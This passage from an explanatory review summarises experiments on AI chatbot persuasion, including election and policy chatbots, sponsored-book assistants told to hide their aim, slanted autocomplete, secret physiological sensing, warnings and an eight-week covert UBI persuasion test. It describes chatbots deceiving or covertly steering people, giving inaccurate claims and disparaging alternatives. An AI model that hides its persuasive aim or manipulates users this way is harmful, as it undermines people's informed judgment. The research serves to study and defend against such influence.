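| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 across all models | −16 for the newer GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
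| Ten times the training computation, open models | +1.8 | Higher |

Although the facts-and-evidence prompt called for high-quality facts, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims under it were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A plausible explanation is that a model runs out of well-documented facts for its side and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones. The last two rows are exceptions to the trade-off. Imitation made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Developers can therefore make a model both persuasive and accurate, but training or prompting it for persuasion alone tends to make it less accurate.

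Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining every method. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 factual claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, or roughly seven per conversation. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation.

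The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one version of the second experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also compared all the experimental conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

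In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. Participants could barely tell the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

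A rough calculation shows how little correcting the errors might achieve. In the *Science* experiments, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Suppose every claim really contributes that much, whether true or false. Removing the seven false claims from a maximally persuasive conversation would then reduce its effect by about 2 points out of 16:

7 × 0.3 ≈ 2

The sixteen or so accurate claims would remain, all supporting one side. This only illustrates how the two harms are connected, because the 0.3 figure is a correlation. Optimising a chatbot for persuasion may also make it produce factual errors, which might lead fact-checkers to notice it. A more careful operator could remove the errors and keep most of the influence.

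### Elections in three countries

Policy opinions may be easier to move than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was given each participant's preferred candidate and the issue or personal quality that mattered to them. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation.

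People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris one (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). In Canada, the gap between chatbots for the Liberal Mark Carney and the Conservative Pierre Poilievre was 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6). In Poland, the gap between chatbots for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski and the right-wing Karol Nawrocki was 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2). Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so it's not directly comparable with the 9.4 points from the *Science* experiments, which were measured against a control group that heard no argument.

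In the American experiment, the effect was larger than average among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

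Americans may have moved less because they already had firm views of both candidates. In a smaller experiment that supports this explanation, Lin and colleagues had about 500 people discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong view, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure, compared with a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. Measure 12 is closer to this case than to a presidential election, since few voters would have settled opinions on a county bus tax.

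The American chatbots were also told to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other side from voting. Their instructions suggested arguing, for example, that a single vote makes no difference. Afterwards, supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2.5 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. Opponents' ratings did not measurably fall.

In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate scored lower for accuracy. The gap was about 22 points out of 100 in the United States, 6 in Poland and 5 in Canada. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' information, so that one side's campaign spreads more errors even when the chatbots are told to use facts. When Lin's team had twelve other models write opening messages for the American experiment, every model showed the same gap.

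But the accuracy scores, which an AI model with web search assigned, reflected slant as well as factual error. In the examples that Lin and colleagues published, the model gave a passage praising Harris's transparency 0 out of 100, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased". A passage on Trump's education policy got 20, partly because it left out the drawbacks of school choice. Other low scores reflected real mistakes, such as the claim that Harris still supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan that she had dropped.

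To test the scoring model for political bias, the researchers asked 801 people, about half Democrats and half Republicans, whether they agreed with its verdicts on 80 statements. On average, they agreed with all 80, but seeing the verdicts first may have swayed them. The accuracy gap probably reflects both errors and one-sidedness, in unknown proportions.

Two results from the same study suggest that persuasion does not always depend on falsehood. The ballot-measure chatbots had some of the largest effects, yet their median accuracy score was 90 and hardly differed between the two sides. In Canada, telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap between them from 10.0 points to 4.2 and lowered their accuracy, so the more persuasive chatbots were also the more accurate ones. In Poland, the same instruction cut the gap from 9.9 points to 2.2 without a clear change in accuracy.

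### Campaign advertisements, champion debaters and canvassers

David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than traditional campaign advertisements usually achieve. Earlier research had found AI and human persuaders about equally effective on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), but individual results varied widely. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and most comparisons used a single written message, several of them by GPT-3.

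Experiments with newer models and full conversations have produced different results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 Americans. Their first experiment included a real advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. The advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. These figures cannot be compared with Hackenburg's because they measure the share of people who supported the policy, while his measure points on a scale.

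On a second issue, a higher minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and raised the share of participants who did not support it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen's team used an earlier study to estimate the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points, after adjusting for differences between the participants. The immigration comparison is therefore more reliable. On both issues, the chatbot conversation took longer than the advertisement, with a median of seven turns and 614 words. The results compare one conversation with one advertisement, and don't measure the effect of either per minute or per dollar.

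In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the most people (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The averages are imprecise, but the order was the same on both issues. No model refused to argue for its assigned side in the first experiment, and the researchers recorded only one refusal in the second.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, funded a more demanding comparison with people. Hackenburg and colleagues matched participants at random with an AI model or a human persuader in a live text chat about British policy. The people they recruited included:

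- 132 ordinary online workers, who moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale
- 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament, who moved it by 7.2
- 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who moved it by 6.9
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who moved it by 8.3

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect on opinion rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

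Speed explains much of the difference. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. The chat software had some effect too, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Debaters might do better where they can do both, or face to face.

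This result helps explain why the older studies found no difference. A chatbot that writes one short message can't benefit from its speed, and even the newer models only matched the debaters when length and pace were equal. But the newer experiments also used more capable models, so the change of format may not fully explain why their results differ from the older ones.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots persuade through the volume of information they provide. The results of both Hackenburg studies and the no-facts test by Lin's team fit that explanation. But Chen and colleagues gave their models the facts-and-evidence prompt that worked best in the *Science* experiments and found that it had no overall advantage. It slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers was not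 linked to opinion change. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest link, but a chatbot may urge action more often when someone already seems convinced. Information probably matters for many models, but telling a chatbot to use more of it does not reliably make it more persuasive.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

A chatbot that changes people's survey answers may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7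 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about £0.08 more to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few versions, a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. Still, the facts-and-evidence prompt again did well at changing opinions but was the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix strategies.

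Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A chatbot could therefore change the outcome of a campaign by mobilising one side's supporters without changing anyone's opinion, and a survey that asked only about opinions would not detect this.

In the comparison with human experts, the AI also raised more money. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

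Both effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A 13-point shift the day before a vote could therefore change the result, but it would mostly have worn off if the conversation had taken place the previous winter.

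### Paid attention and open persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part for money, and most stayed for a conversation of several minutes on a subject the researchers had picked. Few people who ask a chatbot when ballots are due will go on to debate the bus tax for nine minutes. If only one user in fifty did, to take an invented figure, the 9.4-point shift in the *Science* experiments would average about 0.2 points across all users. Survey experiments can't measure the real proportion. They also exclude competing messages, whereas a voter who hears one side from a chatbot during a campaign may hear the other from friends, news reports or a different chatbot.

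Some participants may have said they changed their minds because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. That can't explain all of the results, because part of the effect was still measurable months later and many people signed petitions in their own names.

The greater problem for studying hidden influence is that the persuasion was easy to see. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the *Science* experiments, the consent form mentioned only a possible conversation with an AI model, but people then spent several minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side throughout. The comparison with debaters and canvassers concealed the most, because nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, but the partner's aim was still plain from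 the messages. These experiments therefore can't show whether people would notice a slant that a chatbot tried to hide.

These experiments also don't show whether concealment would make a chatbot more or less persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues describe a psychological theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it. A hidden slant would avoid that resistance. But a chatbot that has to look neutral can't make 37 claims for one side or urge the user to call a representative, and it has to wait for the subject to come up. When Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion in ordinary use over eight weeks, the effect was much smaller than in these experiments.

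## Laboratory experiments: whether people notice being steered

A voter who reads the one-sided answer about Measure 12 might notice its slant towards the tax, the intent of whoever set up the chatbot to win votes, or a shift in their own opinion of the tax since the conversation began.

People can notice a slant, the intent behind it, or a change in their own views, and still miss the other two. A reader may see that an answer is one-sided and wrongly assume that it had no effect on them. If nobody chose the slant, there is no intent to notice. Someone who knows that a conversation changed their mind may credit good arguments and never wonder what the chatbot left out. Influence stays hidden when people miss both the slant and the intent. Noticing a change of view helps people undo the influence, because they know which opinions to reconsider. Researchers usually ask about only one or two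 of the three, so detection rates from different experiments often measure different things.

### A slanted writing assistant

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write short essays on disputed issues. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had told which side to favour. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which participants could accept by pressing the tab key. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

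In the first of two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and they later placed themselves nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

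About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions moved too. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group to begin with.

The second experiment used a newer model and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's final answer with their earlier one. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, and people who wrote alone did not move.

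Few of them noticed. Roughly three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", so at most about a quarter objected to the slant. The question combines two judgments, however, and someone who saw the slant but agreed with it might still have said yes. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. They were wrong as a group, given the average shift of half a point, but some of them were right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everyone moved.

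Interviews by some of the same researchers help explain why the writers felt unaffected. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that was either for or against it. The participants then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and evaluated the assistant's suggestions instead. They felt in full control because they could always reject or edit those suggestions.

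That control covered each sentence but not the choice of subject. Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions and found that seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. A writer who checks only whether they agree with a suggestion will accept one that is true but one-sided.

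Williams-Ceci suggested three ways biased writing might then change an opinion. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments could not separate these explanations. The team had already reported an effect on writers' opinions in an earlier study, covered in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

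### A shopping assistant with something to sell

Asking people about "balance" shows whether they sensed a slant, but not whether they could say what the AI favoured. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested both. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive their choice after the study. Without telling them, the researchers picked a random fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored", so these books were no better on average than the others, and an unsteered shopper would choose one about 20% of the time.

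| Form of promotion | Shoppers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

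Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and it was similar for all five models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers.

The detection score combines two answers. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Someone who named two books and got one right scored 50%, while anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the openly persuading chatbot, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

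0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 17.9%

When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% of people reported bias, and 68.0% of their answers about which books it was pushing were correct. Most people scored zero because they never suspected anything.

Asking people to name the books also guards against lucky guesses. Among search users who reported bias, only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to chance. Dividing search users' overall score of 2.9% by that figure implies that about 12% of them reported bias, even though the search engine had barely affected their choices. The 14.6% who suspected the concealed chatbot is therefore only slightly above a background level of suspicion. Asking only "Did you notice any bias?" would have made the concealed chatbot look easier to detect than it was.

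The score has the opposite problem in the group that saw labels, where it averaged only 35.1% even though the labels were in plain view. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without treating them as evidence that the chatbot was biased. If so, these shoppers knew about the sponsorship but missed how the chatbot was arguing for the sponsored products.

### Why hiding the aim weakened the persuasion

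The instruction to hide lowered the detection score from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also lowered the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. In the transcripts, Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot described sponsored and other books more alike when it was told to hide. When it persuaded openly, it tied its description to the shopper's own tastes 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. It added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. With instructions to hide, these gaps shrank to 33, 38 and 8 points, and the extra length of the sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29.

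Shoppers can notice this kind of unequal treatment, and it also seems to be what persuades them. When the researchers adjusted for the chatbot's techniques and wording, the 20.5-point gap between open and hidden persuasion shrank to 1.7 points. This doesn't prove that the techniques caused the gap, because the models chose them in response to each shopper. But it supports the explanation that a chatbot has to favour a product less to hide that it favours it.

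Concealment cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. People chose sponsored books 38.8 points more often with the open version than with the search engine, and 18.3 points more often with the concealed version. An operator who fears exposure might accept the smaller effect.

Making the alternatives look worse was more strongly linked to shoppers choosing a sponsored book than praising the sponsored book was. The best predictor was adding caveats to other books, followed by describing them flatly. A shopper is unlikely to notice this, because a dull description of one book looks like an honest opinion. Fact-checkers would not have caught much of it either, because outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, although embellishment was 43 points more common.

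The researchers also offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. Few people reversed their choice after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point among search users. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But the test may have been too blunt, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40.

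### Accurate summaries with a slant nobody requested

In both of these studies, the researchers told the AI what to favour. Most people who ask a chatbot about history aren't using one with such instructions, but its answer may still favour one side. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

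Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, while readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers told the model to write from a liberal viewpoint, the average rose to 3.67, so the unrequested slant had about half the effect of the deliberate one. When they told it to write from a conservative viewpoint, the average fell to 3.36, mainly because readers who were already conservative shifted.

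The effect of the unrequested framing is small and rests on two events. It was detectable only in the whole sample, not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Because Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, the experiment shows only that GPT-4o's summaries led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia's did. Shu and colleagues measured readers' opinions but do not report whether anyone noticed the framing, though readers saw only one version of each event and had nothing to compare it with.

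*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group of researchers, reports two experiments in which people who read AI-written historical summaries did better on tests of factual knowledge than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. A chatbot could therefore leave its readers both better informed about a strike and more sympathetic to strikers, and someone checking only for factual errors would see only the gain in knowledge.

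AI summaries can influence people who are not talking to a chatbot. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of four public issues. Compared with people who saw no summary, participants shifted their attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards the side the summary took. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. In an earlier study, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans used chatbots without being told that they had a partisan slant. The slant influenced participants' opinions and decisions regardless of their prior beliefs.

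*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries often removed a political lean that was in the original article. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones received neutral summaries. But when a summary of a neutral article did lean, it was more likely to lean toward the publisher's side than the opposite side. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones.

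### A chatbot that read its users' pulse

A chatbot can be open about its side in an argument and still hide how it chooses its words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people who wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size. In each of four conversations, a chatbot argued against an opinion that the participant had chosen to defend. In half of the conversations, it also received the headset measurements and was told to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the measurements. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

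While the measurements were secret, participants rated the chatbot that received them 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the one that didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases when it received the measurements and 12 of 46 when it didn't.

The sample is very small, and the two versions differed in their instructions as well as their data. The version with measurements asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might persuade people whether or not it had read their mood correctly. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed. The ratings also fell without a matching drop in how far opinions moved.

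Knowing about the sensing did not help people recognise when the chatbot was using it. One participant knew the chatbot's side, its aim and its use of the signals, but still could not connect any of them to a particular reply, and said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### Why some warnings fail and others work

Williams-Ceci's team expected warnings to protect people. In their second experiment, they told some writers beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

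The labels in the book experiment did little better. With them, people chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that could be chance. The published margins of error imply a rough 95% interval from a 12.5-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Halving the chatbot's advantage over the search engine would have taken a reduction of about 19 points. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed slightly for other reasons.

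Yet a short warning nearly halved the effect of a chatbot that argued about politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave participants a four-sentence warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. A chatbot then argued against each participant's view on housing or on one of 15 other political questions. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

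The content of a warning partly explains the difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. With no disclosure, opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label, based on the European Union's design, left the effect practically unchanged at 13.1 points. When the researchers added the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

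The label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. The instructions did add new information, and people who read them were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and silently argued back more.

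But a warning can reduce persuasion without revealing an intent to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. A general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts had no effect. A notice that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party reduced persuasion by 23%, although it described the bias as inadvertent. Adding facts that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party brought the reduction to 28%. People who saw this version wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

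The successful warnings all gave people a reason to treat the chatbot as an opponent. One said that it might have motives of its own, another showed people its instructions, and the third linked it to a party they disliked. Williams-Ceci's warning told writers that their assistant was biased, which is closer to the general notice that failed. This explanation fits the book shoppers less well, because the researchers had clearly told them that the chatbot would promote some products.

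The task may explain the rest. In a political argument, people usually have a view to defend, and they can see the chatbot's claims and dispute them. A co-writer's suggestions appear in the middle of the user's own sentences, and the user may not treat them as claims. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" can discount the praise for that book, but the chatbot seems to have influenced shoppers largely through its unlabelled descriptions of the other books. To correct for those descriptions, the shopper would need to know what was good about the other books. A voter warned that the Measure 12 chatbot favours the tax would have the same problem, because the warning would not supply the missing facts about poor households or the last bus levy.

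None of these experiments gave people the same warning for both an argument and a shared task, so the explanation is untested. Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in the models, topics or wording.

### Resisting without noticing

Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestion. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *AI Watchdog*, using a tool that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when it detects manipulation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured particular brands or steered them in other ways. One group had no help, two groups received a briefing in advance, and two received alerts during the conversation.

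Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the replies that the researchers had designed to manipulate them. None of the four kinds of help made people report greater awareness. But simple alerts during the conversation reduced how often people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written response to each alert did not clearly help further, and the advance briefings did not significantly reduce compliance.

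With about 30 people in each group, these figures are imprecise, and someone may notice a problem without flagging it. Still, the result suggests that people can resist an influence they don't report noticing. They can also notice one and follow it anyway. Participants flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot implied human feelings or experiences, the highest rate for any kind of reply, but followed 73% of the recommendations that came with them. A low detection rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how much influence a chatbot has. All of these tests were also short, which gave people less opportunity to become suspicious than the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* did.

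Warnings meant to guard people against slant can protect mistaken beliefs as well as sound ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether warned participants could still tell good evidence from bad.

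Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosing a chatbot's instructions also depends on the operator reporting them honestly. The effect of disclosure may weaken as people get used to seeing it. For a slant like the one in GPT-4o's history summaries, there may be no persuasive instruction to disclose. If developers knew which way the model leans, they could tell readers. But a warning that works by making the chatbot look like a political opponent would do little for readers who already share its lean.

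## The eight-week field experiment on hidden persuasion

Outside paid survey experiments, a persuasive message has to reach people before it can change their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in treating receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. In their survey experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen them. They estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but that a campaign would struggle to get many people to talk to its chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is harder.

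The owner of a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and could try to persuade them covertly by adding a paragraph to the system prompt and waiting for a suitable conversation. In November 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that the strong results of persuasion studies had not carried over to the real world. Later that month, Velez and colleagues published a randomised test that provides the most direct evidence so far on hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use.

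### An assistant built for the study

Velez and colleagues built their own AI assistant so they could change its instructions for only some users. It could search the web and hold spoken conversations, and users could import their preferences and past conversations from another chatbot. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, unless the user switched to Anthropic's more capable Claude Sonnet 5.

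In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100. Of those who stayed active and entered the main experiment, 52% were Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. These participants were also more likely to have voted in recent elections.

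Participants first used the assistant for about four weeks, and their trust in it grew over that time. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the assistant argued against the user's view on one policy whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction, and the final survey included a chat about something harmless.
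- **Open persuasion (632 people):** the assistant also had no such instruction, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

To make the groups alike from the start, the researchers sorted people into blocks of 20 with similar opinions, habits and trust in the assistant, and divided each block among the groups. From 5 August, they paid each participant $4 for every week in which that person had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

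### Universal basic income and a restrained instruction

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), meaning unconditional payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because it is relevant to many everyday questions. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Opinions on UBI should also be relatively easy to change, because politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas.

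The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. If one of these gave it an opening, it was to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences supporting its assigned side "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no suitable opening came up. For example, a user who asked how to budget after losing shifts at work might get ordinary advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed income would help in such weeks.

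People who supported UBI got an assistant that argued against it, and people who opposed it got one that argued in favour. For neutral participants, the researchers chose the assistant's side at random. They instructed the assistant to argue against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519. The results therefore measure how far people moved towards the assistant's side, not whether support for UBI rose or fell.

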